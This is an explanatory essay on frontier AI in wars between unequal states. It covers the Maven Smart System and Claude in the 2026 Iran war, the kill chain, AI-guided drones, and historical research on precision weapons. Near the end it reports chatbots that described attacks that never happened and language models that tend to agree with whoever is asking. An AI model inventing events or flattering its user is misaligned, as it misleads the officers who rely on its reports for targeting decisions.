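# Frontier AI and War Between Unequal States

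## What counts as an unequal war, and where does AI enter it?

In an unequal war, which scholars also call an asymmetric war, one side has several times the other's military and economic resources. Strong states have fought weak ones throughout history and have not always won. In recent years some strong states have used artificial intelligence in these wars to pick out targets in satellite images, merge intelligence from many sources and help staff plan strikes. Weaker states have acquired thousands of cheap drones, and some drones now carry small AI systems. Researchers and officials disagree about whether AI makes unequal wars more likely, shorter or deadlier, and whether cheap drones are enough to offset the stronger side's advantage.

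The war in Iran is a concrete example. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked. The first targets included command posts, air defences, airfields and launch sites for missiles and drones, according to *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026), an announcement by U.S. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran responded with over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first week. Feldstein's *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026) puts the cost of one Shahed-136, a drone that flies to its target and explodes, at $20,000 to $50,000.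 The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end the war but were still exchanging strikes in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### How unequal is unequal?

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) measured each side's power by multiplying its armed forces by its population at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because a great power has commitments elsewhere and can rarely send all its forces to one war. He called a war asymmetric if the stronger side's halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which is a ratio of ten to one before halving. He also required an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes raids and skirmishes. Weak sides won nearly 30 percent of the wars between 1800 and 1998 that met these criteria. Other scholars use lower thresholds. T. V. Paul,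 who studied why weak states attack strong ones, set his at two to one.

The yardstick leaves out money, aircraft and software, so it understates the gap between the United States and Iran. The United States has roughly 1.3 million active troops and 340 million people, and Iran has roughly 600,000 and 90 million. Troops multiplied by population gives the United States about eight times Iran's total, or four times after halving, so on these round figures it does not reach the five-to-one threshold alone. Adding Israel brings the ratio to just under five. Yet hardly anyone would call this an even match. Feldstein put the damage to Iran's economy by mid-May at $270 billion, or 57 percent of its yearly output, which implies an economy of about $470 billion. The American economy is more than sixty times as large, and it pays for the satellites, bombers and data centres that American forces depend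 on. Five to one is best treated as a rough guide, with the size of each economy considered alongside the number of soldiers.

Gaza is a different kind of case because Israel fought an armed group there, not a state. Arreguín-Toft expected similar dynamics between governments and rebels, and he may be right. But it is hard to learn from a war against a group that already lived under its enemy's blockade whether one state will attack another, or can deter it. Gaza does offer evidence about targeting. Israeli forces used a program called Lavender to flag suspected militants, as many as 37,000 in the first weeks, and by Feldstein's account staff sometimes took as little as twenty seconds to authorise a strike.

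### One launcher through the kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The American version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It goes back to a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

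The chain from sighting a target to striking it could be fast before AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for one strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and its bombs had hit the site by 3 p.m. About four-fifths of the hour passed before the bomber turned. The strike did not kill Hussein, and American troops caught him eight months later.

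In a hypothetical case, a weaker state hides a truck carrying a ballistic missile in a tunnel. At night the truck drives out, parks by a road, raises the missile, fires, and returns underground within the hour. The stronger state wants to destroy the truck before it fires.

The truck can be found only if a satellite, drone or radar records it and somebody notices. Noticing is often the harder part. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Image recognition software does the first pass. Engineers train it on labelled pictures of launchers, tanks and ships, and it draws a box around anything that resembles them, such as a long truck on a road that was empty an hour ago. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg feature, reports that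 Central Command's chief technology officer said such software had located rocket launchers in Yemen. A language model, which learns to read and write from vast amounts of text, can help less directly. A former technology chief of the Maven programme said such models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns across time. In the invented case, the pattern might be that trucks leave this tunnel on nights when a certain radio goes quiet.

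A truck marked in an image as a possible target may be a water tanker or a plywood decoy. The joint targeting manual of the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) therefore requires staff to "fix" a target, which means confirming what it is, locating it precisely enough to aim at, and estimating how long it will stay vulnerable. Data fusion software helps by putting radar returns, intercepted signals, drone video and older reports on one map. An analyst can then see that the truck stands where a missile unit's radio transmitted ten minutes ago. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the Maven project's founding director, said his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The weakness of fusion is that it merges outdated records as readily as current ones. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians.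 O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its own findings.

Then the truck starts to move, and someone has to track it. If the sensors lose it under a bridge, the manual requires staff to return to the fix step, and perhaps to the search. Image recognition can follow a vehicle from frame to frame, and fusion software can pass the track from a drone to a radar and back. Language models are of little use at this step because the work consists of watching.

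The fourth step, also called "target", is where people decide. Staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement and a list of places they must not hit. They estimate how many bystanders a strike would kill, choose a weapon, clear the airspace and ask a commander for approval. The manual warns that this can take a long time. Software can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a language model can answer an officer's questions or propose courses of action. In Iran, Feldstein writes, Maven even drafted legal justifications. Such decision-support systems gather data and propose targets or plans, but leave the decision to a person. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insisted in March that humans would always make the final decisions on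 what to shoot. Those people may still have very little time to think. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check.

Engaging means passing the order and sending the weapon. If defenders jam a drone's radio link in the last kilometre, its remote pilot loses the video feed and usually misses. Guidance software aboard the drone can finish the attack without the pilot. Ukraine's Saker Scout recognises 64 types of Russian equipment and can strike after losing its radio or satellite-navigation signal, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

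The last step is assessment. A drone photographs the wreck, image recognition can compare the photo with the earlier one, and staff judge whether to strike again. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how software in Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The chain then starts over. This step measures only whether the truck burned. According to the 2018 manual, a mission can hit the designated target on time and still not achieve its objective.

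The manual also notes that the find, fix, track and assess steps depend heavily on sensors, while target and engage depend heavily on labour and decisions. Image recognition and data fusion reduce the work in the sensor-heavy steps. Language models reduce the work of paperwork and planning around the decision, and they help with searching. The software in the example does not supply the satellite, the aircraft or the bomb.

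### Frontier models and the small models on drones

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the launcher example, only the language models are frontier models. According to CSIS, they learn from web text, books and code and can be used for almost any task, whereas engineers train or tune an image-recognition model on specialised data for one job. Frontier models run on large numbers of expensive chips in data centres. An army that wants to use one for targeting needs a company willing to supply it, a classified network to run it on and military data for it to process.

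Cheap onboard AI is a small model that recognises objects and steers, running on a chip inside the drone. It needs no data centre, and no link once the drone is in the air. Russia's V2U attack drone carries a Jetson Orin, a compact commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia, and Vision of Humanity describes it as picking targets without an operator. A state can have thousands of such drones without access to a frontier model. The image recognition used at a headquarters is also a narrow tool, but it is of little use without the satellites and surveillance drones that only rich states own in quantity, so it belongs with neither cheap onboard AI nor frontier models.

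Weaker states can also skip much of the chain. Unlike launchers, which hide and move, air bases, refineries and large radars stay in place, so a drone can fly to their coordinates without recognising anything. Iran destroyed a $300 million American radar at an air base in Jordan. But its drones became more accurate as the war went on, and Feldstein thinks this was probably due to Russian help with targeting. If so, Iran relied on a stronger state for part of the finding and fixing.

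"AI" is a poor label for what happened over Iran. Cooper spoke of "advanced AI tools" without naming any. Manson's reporting indicates that Maven used both image recognition and Claude, Anthropic's language model. But in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she also said that the thousand targets of the first day were not necessarily because of AI. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase over what was possible before it. That is a strong claim about the whole system, but we can infer little from it about the language model inside. A high strike count is therefore weak evidence about frontier AI in particular.

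### Four outcomes, and why they come apart

People who argue about AI and war often mean different things by "better" or "worse". There are at least four outcomes to measure: whether a war starts, how long it lasts, how many people die and on which side, and who gets what they wanted.

The first three can work against each other. Suppose an unequal war without AI lasts 200 days and kills 20 people a day, or 4,000 in all. If AI shortens it to 50 days and triples the daily deaths to 60, the war kills 3,000, so it is more intense and less deadly. If leaders who expect short wars start two where they would have started one, however, 6,000 people die. These numbers are invented, but most other choices would also show that the length of a war or the precision of a strike doesn't determine the total alone.

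How deaths are divided between the two sides matters for fairness, and it may also affect how long a war lasts. By mid-May the war had killed at least 1,700 people in Iran, by Feldstein's count, while DefenseScoop had reported at least seven American military deaths in about the first ten days. The counts cover different periods, but the imbalance is plain. Arreguín-Toft argued that strong states often lose because a war drags on and pressure to end it builds at home. Software that spares the strong side's troops may reduce that pressure and so lengthen a war it was supposed to shorten.

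Winning is the hardest of the four to measure. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes Cooper as saying that the United States had met its military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. O'Connor, writing in late November, found no conclusive victory after 13,000 targets and nearly nine months, with Iran still striking American forces and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Cooper's and O'Connor's accounts can both be true, because Cooper was describing the damage done and O'Connor was judging what it achieved. The sensible test is to compare what each side said it wanted at the start with what it has at the end, though governments often revise what they say they wanted.

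The United States won quickly in Grenada and Panama in the 1980s and in the Gulf War of 1991, against much weaker opponents and without frontier AI. Air superiority, good intelligence, plentiful munitions and a modest political aim can each produce a short war. An easy victory by a state that uses AI therefore needs to be compared with those earlier ones before crediting AI, and a similar comparison is needed before blaming AI for a war that drags on.

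## What did earlier precision weapons change in wars between strong and weak?

Guided weapons are the closest precedent for AI in unequal wars. For about three decades, only the United States and a few allies had them in quantity, and advocates expected them to bring quick, easy victories. The attacks on the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam show why. American pilots flew more than 800 sorties against it without bringing it down. In May 1972, a small force wrecked it in one raid with laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a spot of laser light on the target. North Vietnam still won the war three years later.

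Political scientists have explained weak states' victories over strong ones by the two sides' stakes, strategies or aims. AI's effect on such wars may depend on which explanation is right. If weak states win because they care more and can wait, a technology that spares the strong side's soldiers could change a good deal, but better targeting will change little if strong states lose because they pursue aims that force cannot achieve.

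### Stakes, strategies and aims

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold it, and within another twenty years an American force of 500,000 had left Vietnam too. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that the weaker side prevailed, while still weaker, because it had stopped fighting on its enemy's terms and had more at stake. The Vietnamese faced occupation, so for them the war was total. They could not invade France or the United States, so for those countries the war was limited, and their governments had to weigh it against taxes, welfare spending and the reluctance of conscripts.

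On this account, the weak side can win without winning battles if it survives and keeps the stronger side's losses rising until the stronger government can no longer persuade its people to continue. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of French forces in Indochina, yet it left the government unable to send more. Mack expected similar pressure in dictatorships, where the dispute would be within the ruling elite. He had already finished the article when Portuguese officers, tired of fighting in Africa, overthrew their government in 1974.

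Mack based the theory on a handful of mostly post-1945 wars, most of which the strong side lost, and he gave no count of wars that the weak side lost despite its high stakes. Arreguín-Toft added that strong states often care more about such wars than their safety requires. Britain fought two small Boer republics because it thought its hold on India depended on the sea route past the Cape, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Unequal stakes also do not explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last a decade.

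His own explanation was strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. For a weak side, an indirect strategy usually means guerrilla war. For a strong side, it means attacking civilians, or a bombing campaign that continues to kill them after it is no longer militarily useful. When both sides choose the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage in power, and it should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on. The weaker side then "converts survival into time and time into leverage", as an essay published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences puts it, because the domestic pressure that Mack described has time to build.

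Arreguín-Toft listed 197 conflicts from 1800 to 1998. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and weak sides won 63 percent of those in which the two sides used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years. Strong sides also won less often over time. In his appendix, they won 28 of the 32 wars that began before 1850, but 21 of the 44 with a recorded outcome that began in 1950 or later. Over the same two centuries, opposite-approach wars rose from about 6 percent of the total to 22 percent, which he took as the reason strong sides won less often.

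These figures rest on few opposite-approach wars and some doubtful classifications. The case counts from his later book, reproduced in a French Ministry of Defence reading note (2013), include 151 same-approach wars and only 22 opposite-approach ones. Weak sides won 14 of the 22, so reclassifying three of those wins as losses would produce a tie. A footnote in the article describes Vietnam as an opposite-approach war, but the appendix lists it as same-approach, along with Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. By the appendix, 12 of the 23 strong-side failures since 1950 came in same-approach wars, where the theory predicts that the strong side will win.

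His scoring of outcomes also exaggerates the decline. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so Korea appears as a defeat for the stronger coalition and the Tamil rebellion as a success for the rebels, although Sri Lanka's army crushed them in 2009. He measured power by soldiers and population, so Israel is classed as the weak side in the Six-Day War of 1967, which it won largely by destroying its enemies' aircraft on the ground. A small state with better technology and training can be the stronger one militarily. The safest conclusion from the dataset is that strong states usually win, that they have won less often since 1950, and that refusing open battle probably helps the weak.

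The political scientist Patricia Sullivan studied the military operations of major powers since the Second World War. These powers failed to achieve their objectives in 39 percent of the operations, according to the University of Georgia's *Power play*. Her 2007 article *War Aims and War Outcomes* explains the failures by how much an aim depends on the other side's cooperation. An army can seize territory or topple a government by force alone, but it needs people's cooperation to make a population accept a new government or a neighbour give up a policy. A strong state can estimate fairly well what the first kind of aim will require. It tends to underestimate the second kind, and it gives up when the war demands more than it was prepared to commit. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, summarises her follow-up work, in which interventions that needed only brute force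 lasted 15 months on average and 75 percent succeeded. Those that needed compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded.

Sullivan's argument is weakest in how it sorts wars by aim. Most wars mix the two kinds of aim, and governments change their aims during a war, so a researcher has to decide which aim was the main one and when to judge whether it was achieved. Governments may also pick easy aims for wars they already expect to win, which would overstate how much force alone explains success in the brute-force wars. Still, her distinction fits the wars that followed better than either of its rivals, as the next four cases show.

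### The Gulf War and the argument over what won it

The United States led all four, each time against a much weaker opponent. The shares of weapons that were guided come from American military tallies, which count bombs and missiles by number.

| War | Guided share | Opening phase | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 8% | 43 days to the ceasefire | Iraq left Kuwait; Saddam Hussein ruled for twelve more years |
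| Kosovo, 1999 | about a third | 78 days of bombing | Serbian forces left; NATO troops stayed for decades |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | nearly 60% | two months to the fall of Kandahar | the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | three weeks to the fall of Baghdad | an insurgency; US troops left in 2011 and returned in 2014 |

Most of the bombs dropped on Iraqi forces in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided, although television viewers saw guided ones fly through ventilation shafts. The US General Accounting Office calculated in 1997 that guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions and 84 percent of their cost. On the first night, stealth aircraft used guided weapons against command posts and air defences in Baghdad, and within days Iraq's air defences no longer worked as a system. Later, aircraft with heat sensors attacked dug-in tanks at night with small laser-guided bombs,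 a practice pilots called tank plinking.

Mobile targets were harder to hit. Iraq fired close to ninety Scud ballistic missiles from trucks that drove out of hiding, like the launcher in the invented case earlier. Coalition aircraft carried out roughly 1,500 strikes on the launchers and connected sites, and aircrews and commandos reported destroying about a hundred launchers. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist, directed the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, which the US Air Force commissioned and published in 1993. His team could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Pilots on patrol saw the flare of a launch 42 times but found something to bomb only eight times. The bombs were accurate enough, but the coalition struggled with the find and fix steps of the kill chain because the launchers stayed in the open for only a few minutes.

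The ground war lasted a hundred hours, and the enemy killed about 240 coalition troops in the whole war. The air force historian Richard Hallion concluded that air power had won the war. Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, disagreed in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood*, pointing out that thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles had survived the bombing and that some of their crews fought. On 26 February, in a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away, a single American cavalry troop met part of a Republican Guard brigade at a place known as 73 Easting. The troop destroyed 28 tanks in 23 minutes without losing anyone.

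Biddle attributed this to the combination of American technology and elementary Iraqi mistakes. The Americans had thermal sights and long-range guns. The Iraqis had posted no proper sentries and had piled sand in front of their tanks, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. He drew on computer re-creations of the battle, in which American losses rose steeply when analysts corrected the Iraqi mistakes but left American technology unchanged. In his view, better weapons greatly increase the harm an enemy suffers for its mistakes but help much less against an enemy who makes few.

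Daryl Press went further in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War and the Future of Warfare* (2001). After more than five weeks of bombing, Iraq's best divisions could still receive orders, move, and take up blocking positions in the desert. He argued that American ground forces were so much better than these divisions that they would have won with few losses even without the long air campaign.

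Critics of Biddle and Press also have a case. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts replied to Biddle in 1997 that he relied too heavily on one battle and on simulations of it. Iraq's front-line conscripts were a large part of its army, and tens of thousands of them deserted or surrendered after weeks of bombing, hungry and cut off, which a count of surviving tanks does not show. It is also hard to know how well the Republican Guard would have fought with working supply lines. Biddle and Press seem right that air technology alone did not decide the war, but neither showed that it was unimportant. Biddle's point about skill is the useful part of this debate for AI, because a strong state that fights a competent opponent should not expect a repeat of 1991.

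The coalition fought the Gulf War to expel Iraq from Kuwait, which it could do by force. President George H. W. Bush also hoped that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam Hussein. Two uprisings followed, but Saddam's remaining troops crushed both. American and British aircraft then patrolled Iraqi skies for twelve years.

### Kosovo and the case against winning from the air

In 1999 NATO used aircraft alone to try to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. President Clinton said at the outset that he did not intend to send ground troops. NATO leaders expected a few days of bombing to be enough, but it took 78 days, during which Serbian forces expelled some 850,000 people. No NATO personnel were killed in combat.

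In the 1999 Kosovo war, guided weapons worked well against bridges, power stations and refineries but badly against an army that hid its vehicles in barns and woods and set out decoys. The Pentagon first announced that 120 tanks had been destroyed. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that an air force team searching on the ground had found 14 wrecks, and NATO's final official figure was 93. By any of these counts, most of the Serbian army withdrew intact.

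Slobodan Milosevic gave in nevertheless, for reasons still in dispute. Russia had stopped backing him, NATO was seriously discussing an invasion, Albanian guerrillas were drawing his troops into the open, and strikes on industry were hurting his supporters. NATO had also softened its terms, dropping its demand for access to all of Yugoslavia and placing Kosovo under the United Nations. In *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, reprinted in *Strategic Studies* (Mahnken and Maiolo, 2008), Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued that it was a mistake to ask whether air power won "alone", because bombing works by adding to other pressures and nobody can separate its share.

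In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and found that bombing regularly makes governments concede only when it destroys the forces they need to carry out their plans, so that further resistance becomes pointless. He called this denial. He found that punishment, which means hurting a population or economy until the government gives way, nearly always fails, because states will endure great suffering over territory and independence, and the bombing turns the public against the attacker. North Vietnam was his main example. Bombing from 1965 to 1968 achieved nothing against a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, but in 1972 it helped to stop a conventional offensive that needed fuel and ammunition every day.

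Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the idea on a larger scale in their 2001 article *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, which covers attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. They found that success was more likely when the target's army was vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. The dataset contains only a few dozen cases, most of them from before guided bombs were common, and it leaves out states that gave in to a threat before any bombing. John Warden, the air force colonel who designed the first plan for the 1991 air campaign, objected to Pape's approach because he believed modern weapons could disable a state's leadership and essential systems all at once, which earlier campaigns could not attempt.

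Kosovo fits poorly with Pape's argument, since NATO damaged Serbia's economy far more than its army and still got most of what it wanted. Pape attributed the outcome to the prospect of a ground invasion. The case also fits poorly with Arreguín-Toft's theory, which predicts that a bombing campaign of that kind will lose to a conventional defence. One case is not enough to overturn either theory, but it suggests that a rich alliance that loses nobody can keep bombing for longer than its opponent expects.

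### Afghanistan and Iraq after the opening weeks

In October 2001 the United States attacked Afghanistan, where the Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda. A few hundred American commandos and intelligence officers joined local militias, located Taliban positions and passed the coordinates to aircraft. Satellite-guided bombs, which cost about $20,000 each and work through cloud, were by then the standard weapon. Kabul fell after five weeks and Kandahar after two months. The publisher of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book described the United States as having won in Afghanistan "in a few months".

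Biddle visited the battlefields and found that the easy phase had lasted only weeks. In early fighting the Taliban stood in the open on ridgelines, and bombers destroyed them from kilometres away. Survivors soon learned to disperse, dig in, hide their vehicles and stay off the radio, and after that the militias had to take positions by close assault. In March 2002 American planners searched the Shah-i-Kot valley with satellites, drones and listening aircraft for days before an attack, but they had found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions when the infantry arrived.

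The American and British invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was faster still. Baghdad fell in three weeks, and the United States had lost about 140 people when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May. By the end of 2011 it had lost nearly 4,500. Removing the government fitted Sullivan's brute-force category, but the aim that replaced it, a stable and friendly Iraq, depended on the cooperation of millions of Iraqis. The war in Afghanistan followed the same course over twenty years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

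American planners also tried to end the Iraq war early by killing its leaders. Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target* counted fifty such strikes, none of which killed the intended target. One was the 7 April strike on Saddam Hussein, whose timing Benitez set out. In *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004), Pape argued that precision weapons had not made this strategy work, because leaders are hard to find and their deaths seldom give the attacker what it wants. Russian missiles killed the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, in 1996, but his fighters retook the capital, Grozny, four months later. Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003 came before the worst years of the Iraqi insurgency. Pape thought the strength of guided weapons was in helping ground troops. An enemy who masses to stop an advancing army becomes an easy target from the air, but if he scatters to escape the aircraft,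 he cannot stop the army.

After Baghdad fell, Iraq had no army left to mass. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) attribute what went wrong next to how modern armies are built. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot, bought or seized food locally and lived among the inhabitants, so they learned to tell insurgents from civilians. A mechanised army brings its fuel and food from distant bases and passes through villages in armoured vehicles. It has far more firepower but knows less about whom to use it on, so it hits the wrong people and creates new enemies.

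"Rage Against the Machines" tested whether mechanised armies do worse against insurgents because they gather less information from local people. It used data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was heavily mechanised. The 101st Airborne, which had few vehicles and patrolled on foot, gathered better information and faced less violence. The comparison is suggestive, but location could account for part of the difference, because the 4th was stationed around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, and the 101st around Mosul.

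Later research has not settled whether armoured vehicles caused the decline. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. If mechanised armies were worse at telling friend from enemy, one would expect them to kill more civilians. Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared differently equipped American and British units that rotated through the same places in Iraq. They concluded that how commanders use a unit has to be considered alongside how many armoured vehicles it has. Nationalism and foreign sponsors also grew stronger in the same century as armoured vehicles, so long-run data cannot show that vehicles alone caused the decline.

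The American special operations campaign in Iraq is a closer precedent for what AI is now expected to do than the bombing campaigns are. Its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, put analysts, interrogators and raiding teams in one network, so that papers and phones from one raid could lead to the next within hours. His forces went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. In June 2006 they tracked down Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and two guided bombs killed him. The violence got worse for months afterwards. It fell in 2007, when the United States sent more troops to live in Iraqi neighbourhoods and many Sunni tribes changed sides. Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared districts in their 2012 article *Testing the Surge* and concluded that neither the extra troops nor the tribes' change of sides would have been enough alone. The raids may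 have helped by keeping the insurgents off balance while the politics changed, but the increase in raids did not by itself bring the violence down.

### What the precedent predicts for AI

If AI has the same effects as guided weapons, it will more quickly destroy visible forces such as radars, parked aircraft, command posts and massed tanks, but it will do little for aims that need the other side's consent. The weaker side will learn within weeks to hide, scatter and wait, and the attacker will begin to run short of worthwhile targets, as American commanders reportedly did over Iran by July 2026. A government that wants to seize or destroy something will probably succeed sooner, but one that wants its opponent to behave differently for years will be in roughly the same position as the United States in Iraq in 2003.

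The comparison in the table makes guided weapons look worse than it should. Long-term results got worse as the share of guided weapons rose, but the aims also grew, from freeing Kuwait to remaking Afghanistan and Iraq. Nobody knows how these wars would have gone with unguided bombs, though the opening phases would probably have lasted longer and the final results would probably have been no better.

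AI could break the pattern because image recognition and data fusion are meant to help armies find targets. Guidance made weapons better at hitting targets, but the failures in the Iraqi desert and the Shah-i-Kot valley were failures to find them. Arreguín-Toft held that guerrillas need sanctuary and a supportive population, and his account of the Murid War in the Caucasus shows an army removing the sanctuary. Russian columns could make no headway in the forests of Chechnya, so they felled the trees, and resistance collapsed by 1859. Software that searches every satellite image of a mountain range for disturbed earth might do something similar. A mobile missile force would probably suffer more from this than guerrillas would, because a missile truck is hard to disguise for long, while a guerrilla who hides his rifle at home looks like any other farmer.

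AI could ease or worsen the problem Lyall and Wilson identified, a foreign army's lack of information about the local population. Cheap translation, phone records and the analysis of intercepted messages could give the army some of the knowledge it lost when its soldiers climbed into vehicles. But nineteenth-century garrisons also learned from informers, who talked because they were afraid, were paid or expected the garrison to stay. Software that maps who calls whom gives nobody a reason to prefer the occupier, and an army that relies on it may patrol even less.

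If machines take over more of the dangerous work, Mack's mechanism weakens, because fewer soldiers die. Kosovo is some evidence for this, and Afghanistan is evidence of its limits. From 2015 the United States lost roughly twenty soldiers a year or fewer in Afghanistan, and few Americans paid attention. The war went on for six more years, which suggests that low losses let a strong state fight for longer. But the Afghan government was no better able to survive on its own at the end, and the United States left anyway.

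The remaining difference helps the weaker side. In 1991 Iraq could not have hit a particular radar hundreds of kilometres away, but in 2026 Iran destroyed one in Jordan. Arreguín-Toft mentions a rival explanation for the growing success of weak sides, that the spread of modern small arms made poor countries more expensive to conquer and occupy. Guided bombs never spread like that because they needed aircraft, trained crews and control of the sky, but a drone that costs as much as a car and steers itself with a commercial chip needs none of these.

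## What does frontier AI add to a strong state's forces?

Guided bombs let rich armies hit targets they had already found. The Maven Smart System is the largest attempt so far to speed up the earlier steps of finding targets and deciding whether to strike them. Most public evidence about frontier AI in war also comes from Maven, because American forces have run a frontier language model inside it. Maven as a whole appears to save a great deal of staff work, but there is much less evidence about the language model itself. In Iran, the number of strikes probably depended more on bombs, aircraft and target lists than on software.

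### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to run image recognition over drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, left the next year after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. The project has several parts, and the Smart System is the one staff see on their screens. CSIS explains that the image-recognition models are a separate part and only one of the Smart System's inputs.

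In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include the positions of friendly forces as well as the images, radar returns and intercepts in the launcher example. Many came from systems with their own formats, so before Maven, analysts went from terminal to terminal, sometimes collecting printouts.

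In the Pentagon's Maven system, an image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a possible launcher, and a person confirms or rejects the label. If the label is confirmed, the user clicks on it, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and missile units that could reach the spot. The user picks one and sends the proposal to a commander. If the commander approves, the order goes out from the same screen, and the same feeds show the result. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

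Nothing in this sequence needs a frontier model, and the image recognition in it took years to become useful. Maven sent its first models to Somalia in December 2017. The boxes flickered on and off because the software processed each frame of video separately, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They tried again after a specialist joined them, and a model then picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, Manson told Tech Policy Press. In 2022 the models failed over Ukraine because engineers had trained them on the Middle East, and they could not reliably pick out Russian tanks in snow. The map also often lagged by eight seconds because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. Engineers quickly collected new pictures and retrained the models, but a senior commander still gave Maven a C-plus in 2023, Manson told Fresh Air (2026), an American radio programme.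 A strong state will therefore probably benefit most from such software against a country it has photographed for years, as the United States had with Iran, and least in a war it did not expect.

### What the language model does

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership that made Anthropic the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. Claude speeds up the steps between a detection and a decision, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. It does not find targets in images. On Fresh Air, Manson said Claude could help with everything short of the sign-off, including matching weapons to targets.

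In the invented case of the missile truck, an analyst with a new detection wants to know whether the site has come up before, what is near it and which unit the truck belongs to. The answers may be scattered across forty reports, some in a foreign language. A language model can read and summarise them in moments, draft the target file and suggest two or three ways to strike. This saves time, provided the reports are reliable and staff check the draft.

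Palantir's documentation, which CSIS has reviewed, describes several such tools. One answers questions about documents that staff upload, and another lets people who can't program build small functions. A third helps staff search the rules on what the United States may share with each ally, a notoriously slow process that can delay intelligence. Pigman's *AI at war* (2026), an AFP explainer, adds that letting people ask questions in plain language opened Maven to many more users. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). But a war began between those months, which could by itself explain the increase.

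Language models also make mistakes. Manson spoke to people in the military whose chatbots had described attacks that never happened, and to a former adviser to Central Command who worried that the models tend to agree with whoever is asking. Officials told her that the software checks for such errors before it answers, but she has not seen it do so. A false summary may do more harm than a false yellow box, because the user can check a box by looking at the picture in it, but has to read the forty reports to check a summary.

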